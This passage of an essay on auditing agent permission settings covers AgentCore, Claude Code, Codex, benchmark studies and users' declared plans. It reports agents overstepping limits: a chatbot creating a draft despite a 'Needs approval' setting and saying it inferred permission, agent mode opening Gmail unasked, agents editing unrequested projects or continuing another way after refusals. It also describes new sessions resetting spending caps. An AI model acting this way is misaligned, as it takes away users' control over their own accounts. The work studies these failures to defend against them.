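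The researchers inspected every case that passed the automatic comparison and found none in which both translations contained the same invented rule. This is encouraging, especially because the same model, GPT-5.4, wrote both. But agreement between the translations doesn't prove that either is faithful to the manual. None of these methods can be relied on to recover a requirement that nobody wrote down, or to correct a user who said the wrong thing.

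A checker could compare two translations of the user's words to decide what to ask the user. Suppose the user wants an agent to share receipts with their accountant. One translation takes "receipts" to mean files marked as receipts, and the other takes it to mean everything in the "Purchases" folder. The solver can find a request on which they differ, such as uploading a warranty from that folder, and the checker can ask whether the accountant should have it. The user can answer without reading a formula. But if both translations identify the accountant by profession, the solver will find no difference there, and the checker won't ask which accountant the user meant.

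## Auditing the permission settings of deployed agents

A solver needs the rule set as well as a faithful translation of the user's words. The household's rules came as a finished list of six lines, but real products rarely supply one. Some restrictions are on a settings page, others are in a file, in the network or in the account the agent logs in to, and some approval settings leave the decision to a language model. An auditor has to find out which of these apply before a proof about them is useful.

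### The procedure

An audit can run in six steps:

1. Recover the rules in force from every layer that can refuse a request, including the operating system, the network and the services the agent uses.
2. Fix the vocabulary, so that one description of a request contains everything those layers look at.
3. Collect declarations from the people the agent works for, and write them out as declared plans.
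4. Check for blocking with floors, liveness checks and searches over whole plans, and check for excess with ceilings.
5. Replay each finding in the real system.
6. Repeat the audit after every change to the rules, the tools or the product.

Leaving out a layer in step 1 can reverse a verdict. If there are n layers, each allows its own set of requests, S₁ to Sₙ, and any layer can refuse, then the agent can make only the requests in

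S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

A ceiling holds for S if at least one layer satisfies it, but a floor holds only if every layer satisfies it. A liveness check has to run on all the layers together, because each layer can pass on its own while the combination fails. Suppose the household's rules let the agent deliver the receipts only through the portal, and the agent's maker limits its network access to a list of sites that includes the mail server but not the portal. Each layer allows some way of delivering the receipts, but no request gets through both, so the agent can't deliver them.

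In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents restricted to a list of 205 permitted domains, which they adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. Most of the domains belong to code hosts, software repositories and cloud services. An agent restricted to that list probably couldn't reach an accountant's portal, even if a household's own rules allowed it.

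It is harder to define when rules allow too much than when they block something the user needs. MiniScope, one of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest set of privileges necessary. But the household may tomorrow need a permission that is excessive for today's plan. The household's rules let the agent upload any file to the accountant's portal, so a check that it can upload only receipts fails, and the counterexample might be a medical record. Nothing in the declared plan needs that upload, so the household could narrow the rule without losing anything. The permission to read all mail and files also goes far beyond receipts, but the agent can't find the receipts without looking through other things. A person therefore has to review the excess permissions and decide which to remove.

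### Which products an auditor can work with

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS product from the first section, is the easiest product discussed here to audit. AWS announced its general release in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). Security teams write its rules outside the agent's code, in Cedar or in plain English that the product converts to Cedar.

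Claude Code applies its deny, ask and allow rules in a fixed order, so an auditor could translate them into a formula by hand. But the mode matters as much as the rules. Michael and Roesner describe two modes: "auto mode", in which a language model decides the approvals, and bypassPermissions, which removes even that review. An auditor who reads the ask rules without checking the mode could wrongly report that a person approves each deletion.

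Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the user for approval by default when Michael and Roesner tried it in May and June 2026. It also offered a model as a reviewer, which was off unless the user turned it on. Once on, the reviewer covered every tool in the session, so users couldn't, for example, have it review file edits but not emails.

| Product | What an auditor can read | Who handles approvals | What a solver could check |
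|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | the rules and the mode of each | a separate tool call, which a rule can require | all requests under the Cedar rules |
| Claude Code | deny, ask and allow rules, and the mode | the user, or a model in auto mode | the fixed rules, after translation |
| Codex | the settings for the session | the user, or a model if review is on | only restrictions that don't depend on the reviewer |
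| ChatGPT agent mode | no permission settings for its remote browser | nobody | nothing, for lack of rules |

The last row comes from the same tests. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT operates in agent mode. In that mode, ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking for approval, which its ordinary chat mode required.

### What AgentCore checks by itself

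AgentCore automatically runs a solver over its rules when somebody adds or changes one. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that the product first validates the rule against the tools that exist, then analyses it together with all the rules already in force. In the strict setting, the product rejects the rule if there are any findings. Another setting ignores the findings, so an auditor should ask which one the administrators used.

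The documentation describes checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. In one example from AWS, a refund rule meant for customers whose tier is "Gold" or "Platinum" requires both tiers at once, so it can never allow anything. In another, a discount rule covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which is every order. In a third, one rule allows gold customers refunds below $100, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, which cancels the whole permission.

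AgentCore can find these mistakes without knowing a user's plans because they are mistakes for any customer. The household's $500 daily limit is different because it causes trouble only for a user who needs to pay more than that. None of the checks AWS describes takes a user's declared plan as input.

A general check couldn't treat every conflict as an error either, because AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends using prohibitions to make exceptions to broad permissions. A ban on emailing tax files is one such exception. It looks correct, but it also prevents the agent from emailing any receipts kept in the tax folder. To find that problem, an auditor can copy the Cedar rules and test them against the household's own conditions, using AWS's open-source toolkit and the same solver as before. I expect most of the work to be writing the conditions, since the software already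 exists.

Before AgentCore's gateway gives an agent its list of tools, it removes any that the rules would always deny. AWS presents this as a safety measure, since a model can't try to use a tool that isn't on its list. But it also makes the logs less useful for an audit, because they contain no refusals for the removed tools. If the household's rules never allow the agent to send mail, the gateway removes the mail tool, and someone who searches the log for blocked emails will find none.

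### Running the audit on the household

Suppose a company supplies the household's agent and runs it behind an AgentCore gateway. The company has translated the six rules, and an auditor wants to know whether the translated rules block the declared plan.

Fixing the vocabulary for the rules is already somewhat difficult. AWS turns each tool into one action, and the resource in every rule is the gateway, not the file or the payee. A rule can therefore refer to a file's folder only if the tool's inputs or another part of the request include it. If the mail tool identifies attachments only by number, nobody can write the ban on emailing tax files using those inputs.

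The source of an input also matters. In the AWS examples, a customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model fills in the order quantity. If the mail tool had a "folder" input that the mail server ignored, the model could enter "Purchases" while attaching a tax return, and the gate would allow the email. The rule should instead test the file path that the tool uses to fetch the attachment.

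The daily limit needs a rule that looks at earlier payments. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS open-sourced in 2026, can express one. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions about history, which is why Dogwood is a separate language. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* still turns on strict validation for such a rule, so the strict setting alone doesn't show that a solver has analysed the limit.

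An auditor can still reason about it by hand. The closest example in the same documentation forbids transfers once the total over five minutes reaches 3,000. The household needs a longer window, and it has to forbid totals above 500 instead of totals that reach 500, or the gate would refuse a payment of exactly $500. With those changes, a payment goes through when

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ ≤ 500,

where a₁ to aₖ are the amounts of all payment requests in the same session during the last 24 hours, including the current one.

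The household's limit resets each morning, but the translated rule adds up payments over the previous 24 hours. If the agent pays the accountant's $320 at 6 pm and tries to pay the $240 tax bill at 9 the next morning, the gate still counts $560 and blocks the second payment until the evening. The household's rule would allow it that morning. AWS plans to add windows tied to fixed times, according to InfoQ.

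The translated rule is looser in another respect. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the history belongs to a single session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent that opens a new session after the first payment gets a new total, so it could pay both bills in one morning. An ordinary restart could have the same effect, even if the agent isn't trying to evade the limit. The gateway also ends open sessions when an administrator adds or changes a rule about history, and a new session starts with an empty record. If the household corrects such a rule at noon, its agent can spend another $500.

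Which events the rule adds up also matters. If it adds up completed payments, an agent that sends both payments at once can exceed the limit, because the gate checks each one before the other has completed. InfoQ gives AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers that all get past a $5,000 cap. Adding up requests prevents this, but it also counts payments that the gate allowed and the bank rejected, so the rule can block a payment that is well within the limit. If the bank rejected the accountant's fee, a second attempt would bring the total to $640, and the gate would refuse it although no money had moved.

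### Displayed settings and the rules in force

These problems come from the text of a rule, so a careful reader could find them. Others appear only when somebody replays the findings, because the product applies different settings from the ones it displays.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a trial mode in which the product records decisions but doesn't enforce them, so an auditor can easily mistake a rule on trial for one that is enforced. An administrator can apply this mode to a single rule or to a gateway's whole rule set. The rule set's mode takes precedence, so a rule marked "ACTIVE" may not be blocking anything. "ACTIVE" can also be a rule's status, meaning that the product created it successfully, and one of AWS's listings shows a rule with the status "ACTIVE" and the enforcement mode "LOG_ONLY". If someone tried out the household's spending limit in this mode and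 never switched on enforcement, the written rules would block the two payments but the real system would let them through.

Trial mode is useful for audits because it counts the real requests on which a new rule would have changed the decision. AWS recommends looking for a sustained count of zero before enforcing the rule. But the count covers only requests made during the trial, which probably won't include one for an annual tax bill.

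The count can also be misleading when several rules are being tested, because the product compares each one only with the enforced rules. Suppose the household tests a permission to email the accountant and a ban on emailing bank details. The ban changes no decisions, because without the permission the gate already denies every email. Once the household enforces both rules, the ban may start to block emails despite its count of zero.

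Michael and Roesner provide the clearest evidence of a gap between settings and behaviour. They examined 21 research proposals from 2024 to 2026 and five commercial agents. Eleven proposals had formally grounded rules, using methods such as security labels on data, typed languages or temporal logic. None of the 11 had verified enforcement, so the program applying the rules could contain an error even if a proof about the rules was correct. Twelve proposals enforced their rules without leaving the decision to a model, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

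Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents on new accounts, comparing how the settings were supposed to work with what happened. Claude's chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". They chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts and asked for an email. Claude created the draft without asking them, and the call appeared in the browser's log as requiring no approval. When they asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from the prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

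A draft does little harm, and the user had asked for an email, so many people would have approved it. An auditor should still record it as a serious finding, because the product didn't do what its label said. Users could prevent the behaviour only by blocking the tool altogether. If the household's deletion rule worked like this, "only with approval" would be the wrong verdict for the duplicate scans.

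An agent's settings may also give users no way to revoke a permission. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked for permission before deleting files in a folder, and had to ask again in a new session. But the permission remained if the user returned to the old session, and Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it within the app. ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, refused to send an email that imitated a common attack on language models, citing safety checks that didn't appear in the permission settings. A plan can therefore be blocked even when every visible setting allows it.

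Products change quickly, so some of this behaviour may be gone by now, but the method is likely to stay useful longer than the findings. Michael and Roesner began with a clean environment, granted a few permissions and gave the agent tasks it should have been able to complete. They repeated the tasks under each setting in a fresh session, then revoked permission and tried once more. To test payments this way, the household would also need a test account with no real money.

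| Declared step | Verdict from the written rules | What a replay might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the receipts. | allowed | The mail provider refuses the agent's login. |
| Get them to the accountant. | allowed through the portal | The network list leaves out the portal. |
| Pay both bills today. | blocked | The limit is on trial, or a new session resets the total. |
| Delete the duplicate scans. | only with approval | The product deletes them without asking. |

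It's worth sending the test requests directly to the gate as well as asking the agent to make them. The agent may not attempt a forbidden action during the test, and then nobody learns whether the gate would have stopped it.

### When a language model reviews the requests

A model that acts as reviewer has no rule set to prove things about. Its decision may depend on the wording of the conversation, and may differ the next time it reviews the same request. A solver can check the reviewer's written instructions for contradictions once somebody has translated them into a form it accepts, but that doesn't prove anything about the model's decisions.

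Testing is the alternative, but it gives much weaker results. If an auditor sends the reviewer n independent requests that it should refuse, and it refuses them all, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 tests, that is 1%. Even this limit holds only if later requests resemble the tests, and an attacker will try to send requests that don't.

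An auditor can prove more if fixed rules surround the model. AgentCore's rules can use a model's output as one condition among several. In an example from AWS, a transfer goes through only if the recent total is below 60,000, a detector finds no account numbers in the message, and the caller isn't in a blocked group. An auditor who assumes the detector could return any result can still prove that callers in the blocked group can't make transfers, but nobody can prove that messages with account numbers never get through, because the detector may miss one.

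To test blocking, an auditor can run each check twice, as with ask rules, once with the model approving everything and once with it refusing everything. If the results differ, the outcome depends on the model's decision.

### An audit by witness

A witness can show whether a task is possible even when no solver can process the rules. Davidovich and colleagues used witnesses to audit 89 coding tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for command-line agents. Their own benchmark, Boundary-Bench, adds security restrictions modelled on those of large organisations.

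The least strict of the three levels gives the agent full administrator rights and open network access. The middle level removes the administrator rights. The strictest also limits the network to the 205 domains and makes system files read-only, so the agent can write only to its workspace and a few other places. The operating system enforces these restrictions. Nobody tells the agent about them, so it learns of one only when a command fails with an ordinary error message.

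Each of the 89 tasks comes with a reference solution. The researchers replayed these solutions under the strictest policy, and 50 still worked. For the other 39 tasks, they tried to write a new solution that reached the same result within the rules, and succeeded for 32. One original solution downloaded a language model's files from a blocked site, so they used identical copies from a permitted storage service. Others installed software system-wide, and the new versions installed it in the workspace instead. In total, 82 of the 89 tasks have a witness, meaning a solution that works under the strictest policy.

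The researchers call the remaining seven "blocked by design". Six require the agent to write to a location that the policy makes read-only, such as a particular system folder where it must install a program. The proof covers every possible run because the task requires what the policy forbids. The seventh requires one exact file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which the policy blocks. Davidovich and colleagues state that no permitted site has a copy and that nobody can reconstruct the file. This argument is weaker because it depends on a search of the internet, and they had found permitted copies of other blocked files. I think they are probably right, but one copy on a permitted site would prove them wrong.

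Twelve agents, each a model and the software that runs it, then attempted every task three times at each level. Compared with no restrictions, the strictest policy lowered their success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their average cost per task by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase and an 18.0-point drop in success. When the seven blocked tasks are excluded, the agents' success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points, so a good part of the original drop came from tasks that no agent could have completed.

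### Why a failed run doesn't prove that a task is blocked

On the 82 tasks with a witness, about a third of the runs under the strictest policy failed, although by definition the rules blocked none of these tasks. The tasks are hard, and more than a quarter of runs on them failed even without restrictions. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, and agents rarely gave up early.

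A few runs can mislead an auditor, as a larger sample of one task shows. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, tried to build and train an image classifier 100 times without restrictions and 100 times under the strictest policy. It succeeded in 90% of the unrestricted runs and 29% of the restricted ones. An auditor who ran the task three times under the strictest policy would have about a 36% chance (0.71³) of seeing only failures, and might conclude that the policy prevents the task. Even with ten runs, the chance of seeing only failures would be about 3%.

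In another task, compiling the game *Doom* for an unusual processor, all twelve agents failed in all 36 runs under the strictest policy and in all 36 runs without restrictions. The researchers, however, wrote a solution that complies with the policy. The agents' failures show that the task is difficult for them, and an auditor cannot use those failures to judge the rules.

Refusals in the log aren't a reliable sign that a task is blocked either. At least one appeared in 14.4% of runs on the 50 tasks whose original solutions still worked, so a refusal often meant only that the agent had tried an approach it didn't need. On the blocked tasks, 67.8% of runs logged a refusal, and roughly a third left no record of one.

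### Success tests that reject valid solutions

A feasible task can also look impossible when the test for success requires more than the instructions do. One Boundary-Bench task asks the agent to build SQLite, a database program, and make it available as a command. Under the strictest policy, agents built it in their workspace, which satisfied the instructions. But the test checked for the command only where the administrator's account would find it, so all 36 runs failed, as they would have if the policy had blocked the task.

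The researchers changed the test so that it also accepted a copy in the workspace. The success rate rose from zero to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% without restrictions. They made similar repairs to four other tests. One repair raised the success rate from zero to 19.4%, and the other three made no difference. In one of those three, agents had installed a statistics package and computed the right answers, but each had left the package where only its own script could find it. A new session couldn't use the package, so the work was incomplete.

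Davidovich and colleagues repaired the tests only by widening what they accepted. They kept the substantive requirements and each task's instructions unchanged, and ran the same repaired tests at every level. Keeping the task fixed is sensible because an auditor who is allowed to rewrite the goal can make almost any plan feasible. The main results still use the original tests, so they slightly overstate the losses.

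For the household, the same mistake would be to check the accountant's inbox for the receipts. That test would report a failure even if the agent had uploaded every receipt to the portal. The test should check whether the accountant has the receipts, however they arrived.

Tests can also be too lenient, so a false witness can pass them. For a task that involved reading scanned financial documents, the researchers first wrote a solution that didn't perform text recognition, then later replaced it with one that did. Since a passing test may not be enough, someone has to read the witness and confirm that it does what the user wanted.

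Once an auditor has good witnesses, repeating the audit after a rule change takes less work. Any task whose witness still works under the new rules is not blocked, so the auditor only has to search for another way to do the tasks whose witnesses fail.

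## Assumptions about declarations that make the verdict unreliable

An audit can recover every rule, translate the user's words faithfully and replay each finding, and still give the user a wrong answer. Suppose the household's user decided last night to pay the tax bill next week but left it on today's list. The checker correctly proves that the rules block the listed plan, but the user no longer intends to follow it.

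A faulty declaration can make the verdict wrong in two ways. A false "blocked" reports an obstacle to something the user doesn't intend to do, or could do in another way they would accept. The household may then loosen a rule that was doing no harm. A false "not blocked" misses an obstacle to something the user does intend to do, and the user discovers it only when the agent is refused halfway through the task. To avoid both errors, a declaration has to be complete, sincere, settled, current and consistent. It also has to come from somebody entitled to make it, and the rules must not have shaped it.

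### One act under several descriptions

Suppose the user tells the agent to free up 8 GB on the home computer. The rules let the agent delete files in one folder of scans, after asking, and nowhere else. The folder holds 13 GB of scans that exist nowhere else and 10 GB of identical pairs, so only 5 GB is redundant. Assume that somebody approves every request. The verdict then depends on which files the checker lets the agent use:

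| Files that count | Most the agent can free | Verdict on 8 GB |
|---|---|---|
| any file in the folder | 23 GB | not blocked |
| files that have another copy when the plan starts | 10 GB | not blocked |
| files that still have another copy when the agent reaches them | 5 GB | blocked |

The first version matches the user's words exactly, so this isn't a translation error. Its witness may be a run that destroys 8 GB of irreplaceable scans. The second version looks safe but lets the agent delete both files of a pair, because each had a copy at the start. Freeing 8 GB this way permanently loses at least 3 GB of scans. Only the third version matches what the user would have said on reflection, and the rules block that plan.

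Philosophers of action, following Elizabeth Anscombe, say that the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. If a user intends to delete scan 17 to free disk space, and scan 17 is the only copy of the deed to the house, it doesn't follow that the user intends to delete the only copy of the deed.

Unlike intentions, rules apply to an act however the user describes it. A ban on deleting the only copy of a file applies to scan 17 whatever the user calls the deletion, and a solver can replace one name for the file with another without changing the result. Rules also cover effects that nobody intends. Paying the accountant uses up $320 of the day's allowance, and the checker has to count that even though it is no part of anyone's intention. The checker therefore needs all the relevant facts to decide whether a run complies, and the user's own descriptions to decide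 whether the user wanted it.

Leaving a description out of the declaration can also produce a false "blocked". Suppose the user ticks 40 files and says "Delete these duplicates", and a rule forbids deleting the only copy of a file. If one of the 40 has no duplicate, no run can delete them all without breaking the rule, so the verdict is "blocked", even though the user would have been happy with deleting the other 39.

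Two reviewers can disagree about the same act because they describe it differently. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that compares each tool call with the limits of what the user has already approved. In one recorded session, an agent working in one project's folder later deleted a folder from another project. When the researchers replayed the session through Claude Code's auto mode, it approved the deletion as a local file operation. ConLeash flagged it because the user's consent covered only the first project. Across 50 sessions, the researchers counted 291 calls that went beyond earlier consent. Auto mode allowed 285 of them, and ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because its own categories defined what counted as going beyond consent, while auto mode checks for operations that are dangerous in themselves.

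Software practitioners complain about the same gap. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, which its permissions allowed. Another practitioner had turned on full permissions and found extra files and an edited README.

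Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish refusing one action, such as reading a password file, from ruling out anything that requires the password. A checker that assumes every refusal covers only one action will look for another approach, and may offer one that the user thought they had ruled out. Its "not blocked" verdict would then be false.

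Nobody can list in advance everything that would make a plan unacceptable, but it is easier to judge one concrete run. The checker can therefore show the user its witness and state which files have no other copy, what the user could undo, and who would receive what. If the user objects, the checker adds the objection as a condition and searches again. In the example above, two objections lead from the first row of the table to the third, where no witness is left.

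This takes the user's attention and requires a vocabulary that covers details such as the number of copies. Attention is scarce even among professionals. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

### Insincere, outdated and contradictory declarations

A user who wants a higher spending limit can declare a $900 bill that doesn't exist. The checker will correctly report that the rules block this plan, and the household may raise the limit unnecessarily. Hiding a payment causes the opposite error. If a user leaves a $300 birthday present off the list to keep it secret from their spouse, the checker evaluates only the $240 tax bill and reports no problem. But the two payments total $540, which is over the limit, so the gate will refuse whichever comes second. Requiring an invoice for every declared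 payment would catch the invented bill, but it would also reveal the present.

Sincere declarations go out of date. Suppose the user declares in the morning that they intend to pay a tax bill, and the check returns "not blocked". At noon, the garage asks for $300 for the car. If the user decides to pay it today, the morning's verdict is no longer true. The postponed tax bill at the beginning of this section is an example of an outdated declaration producing a false "blocked".

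One remedy is to make declared intents expire. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 48*, a guide to software for controlling agents, the example intent expires after five minutes. That may suit a program that moves money between accounts, but a household would have to renew its plan 144 times between 8 am and 8 pm. Repeating the check when something relevant changes, such as when a new bill arrives, would be more practical, although somebody would have to decide what is relevant. Consent systems don't always support even simple time limits; ConLeash, for example, has no way to express "allow for today".

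A contradictory declaration is easier to deal with. Suppose the account holds $2,000 and the user says, "Pay the accountant's $320 and keep at least $1,700 in the account." The payment would leave $1,680, so the agent can't do both. A liveness check fails, and a checker that doesn't test the declaration for contradictions reports that the household's rules block the plan, even though they allow the payment.

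To find the cause, the checker can repeat the search with all the rules removed. If still no run completes the plan, the obstacle is in the declaration or in the world, and loosening the rules won't help. This takes one more solver run and a question to the user about which demand to give up.

### Plans that users stop having

The household's agent has never been able to send email. After a few months, the user stops asking it to, and everything on the morning list goes through the portal. An auditor who reviews a year of declarations therefore finds none that the missing email permission blocked.

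This could happen with any rules. Let D(R) be the plans that users declare under a rule set R, and B(R) the plans that R blocks. The audit passes if

D(R) ∩ B(R) = ∅.

If users know the rules and declare only what they expect the agent to be allowed to do, the audit passes under any set of rules. Even if the rules deny everything, users declare nothing and the audit passes. The result measures how well users have learned the rules, not whether the rules suit them. Each verdict on a declared plan may be right, but the overall verdict that the rules block nothing users want is a false "not blocked", because users left out what they expected the rules to block.

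The philosopher Isaiah Berlin makes the corresponding argument about political freedom in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He says that Mill in effect defines freedom as the ability to do what one wishes. On that definition, people who can do little of what they wish could become free by wishing for less, which Berlin compares to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg. By the same definition, a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to lose their original wishes would have liberated them. Berlin says they might well feel free, but the tyrant would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom". He makes the same point about a "hidden persuader" and his customers, who are closer to the users of a commercial agent.

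Jon Elster raises a similar objection to utilitarianism in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). Utilitarians judge a choice by how well it satisfies people's wants. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. On the utilitarian view, nothing is lost by keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't get them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him on the basis of his opinion. Elster calls wants formed in this way adaptive preferences. The preface to the 2016 edition argues that if wants adapt without end, any action will satisfy them, and utilitarianism gives no basis for choosing between actions. Likewise, checking permission rules against users' declarations is useless if the declarations have fully adapted to the rules, because any rules would pass.

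Some users leave a task out of their stated plans even though they still want it done. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees decides before each request whether the data is too sensitive to share, and if it is, "I just don't use it for that." An audit of this person's requests would find no blocked task involving sensitive data, whatever the rules were. Asking such users what they would like the agent to do, as well as what they want done today, may be enough to identify these tasks. The question won't help with users who no longer want the task done.

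Fitting one's plans to the rules isn't always suspect. A user who reads about the $500 limit, finds it sensible and spreads the bills over a week has made a decision, and the declaration should count. Elster exempts this kind of deliberate adjustment, which he calls character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never says clearly how it differs from forming an adapted preference. Colburn's answer is covert influence. An adapted preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware, so the person hasn't decided on it for themselves. The difference can't be just that character planning is conscious, because people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including the desire for food, and there is usually nothing wrong with those.

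If Colburn is right, a checker could make the user aware of the influence by telling them that the agent has no permission to send mail and asking whether they would use email if it did. A yes reveals a plan missing from the list, but a no is harder to interpret because the user may have thought it over or may only be rationalizing a habit.

A more ambitious reply is to test the rules against the plans that users would have without them, but it is unclear what else would change if the rules were removed. Without a spending limit, for example, the user might never have connected the agent to a bank account, and there would be no payment plans to test. Removing one rule at a time is more manageable, but if two rules discourage the same plan, removing either one can appear to have no effect because the other still discourages it.

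Somebody also has to say what the imagined users would want, and Berlin warns of a "monstrous impersonation" that equates what a person would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. Whoever treats the two as the same can override people's actual wishes in the name of their "real" selves. An agent's maker could loosen every rule on purchases by claiming that customers would want to buy more if the rules hadn't made them timid.

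Berlin objects to the claim that the person has already chosen the imagined thing. A checker can avoid that claim by asking the user about an imagined plan, letting the user reject it, and reporting it separately from declared plans. It could reasonably look for such plans in what users still do by hand and in what new users say they want before they have seen the rules. A user who still emails the accountant by hand every month, for example, still wants that done. But many people would resent being watched outside the agent. New users may not know what an agent can do, and they may later act differently from what they said at the start.

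### Plans that users haven't settled

Yan asked 113 US residents who didn't work in software what they wanted from an assistant, then recorded what they did when supervising it. In August 2026, each of them supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

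Each participant used one of three permission designs. Some approved or refused each action individually. Others had a model reviewer that had already allowed eight of the actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest wrote standing rules, one for each of four kinds of action.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
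| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for overreach that the user approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules caused fewer interruptions than approving each action, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

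Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the user. Under this design, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of them when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

Part of the reason may be that each rule covered too much. The rule on deletion applied to a duplicate itinerary, which the day's goals required the assistant to delete, and to an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to touch. Before writing their rules, participants had judged two examples of each kind of action. Their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases, and in 53 of those they chose "ask" as the rule. The breadth of the rules doesn't explain the choices on private information. Nothing in the day required access to it, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything the assistant needed to do, but 23 of 35 participants, who couldn't have known they would need no exceptions,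 still chose "ask".

The most important result for a checker is that participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier rejected. In 56 cases, a participant said "never" to an example of overreach, then wrote an ask rule, and later received a request for the matching action. Participants approved 24 of these 56 requests. A checker that relied on their first answers would have reported that a ban on these actions blocked none of their plans. That "not blocked" report would have been wrong in 24 cases if the approvals expressed what people wanted, but right if they were careless clicks. Yan didn't collect reasons for the approvals, so the data don't show which they were.

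Unsettled plans can also produce a false "blocked" verdict. People who were asked to approve each action refused about 6% of the actions that the day's goals required. If the rules had blocked one of those actions, a checker would have reported an obstacle even though the user would have refused the action anyway.

Yan's experiment doesn't show that writing one's own rules makes people less careful, because the designs it compares differed in several ways at once: who made the decision, when they made it, and how many actions it covered. The approval rates also leave out people whose rule was "never", since they received no requests. When the assistant tried to read private messages, 17 of the 23 people under standing rules who received the request approved it (74%), compared with 35% of people who decided on each action separately. But another ten people under standing rules had a rule that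 refused it, and two had a rule that allowed it, so the assistant got to read the messages of 19 of all 35 (54%). About half of the gap for this action therefore comes from counting only the people who received a request.

Yan also recruited extra people for the standing rules after the random assignment had ended. This seems harmless, since the difference between standing rules and approval of each action was 25.0 points in the original sample. A more serious limitation is that the day was simulated and nobody's own money was at stake. "Overreach" also means only that the assigned task didn't call for the action, and some of these actions were popular. For example, all 31 people whose rule required the assistant to ask before sending messages or making calls let it phone the airport to confirm the flight.

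A checker could insist on firmer decisions, but these can also block necessary actions. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 that were needed that day. Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them and, when they keep giving the same answer, proposing narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

Inferring plans from past approvals is risky. Among the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said they cared about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Their participants were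 volunteers reporting on themselves, and people probably understate their own carelessness.

Suppose a user has hurriedly approved fifty software installations and now adopts a rule against installing software. A checker that treats those approvals as declarations of intent will warn that the rule blocks what the user usually does. This is a false "blocked" verdict if the user wrote the rule to end that habit.

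People seem more willing to grant standing permission when it is narrow. ConLeash lets a user limit a permission, for example to attaching files from one folder to emails to one recipient. An ordinary prompt offers only "allow once" or "always allow" for the whole email tool. Li and colleagues had 16 people do three tasks with each kind of prompt. Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when it came with limits and in 13.3% when it didn't. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, so an unlimited grant in an agent's settings is poor evidence of what the user wants.

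In three further tasks, the participants stated limits in their own words, such as never sending a certain tax form to others. ConLeash translated and enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The other three were too vague. For instance, "don't touch my photos" might forbid only editing them or also looking at them.

The study is small, its participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and the system's designers ran it. It also didn't follow participants long enough to show whether they still wanted the permission a month later. They decided in the middle of a task, with the file and the recipient in front of them, while Yan's participants wrote rules for a day they hadn't seen. That difference alone could explain much of why this study's participants were more willing to commit.

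### Declarations by the wrong person, or by the agent

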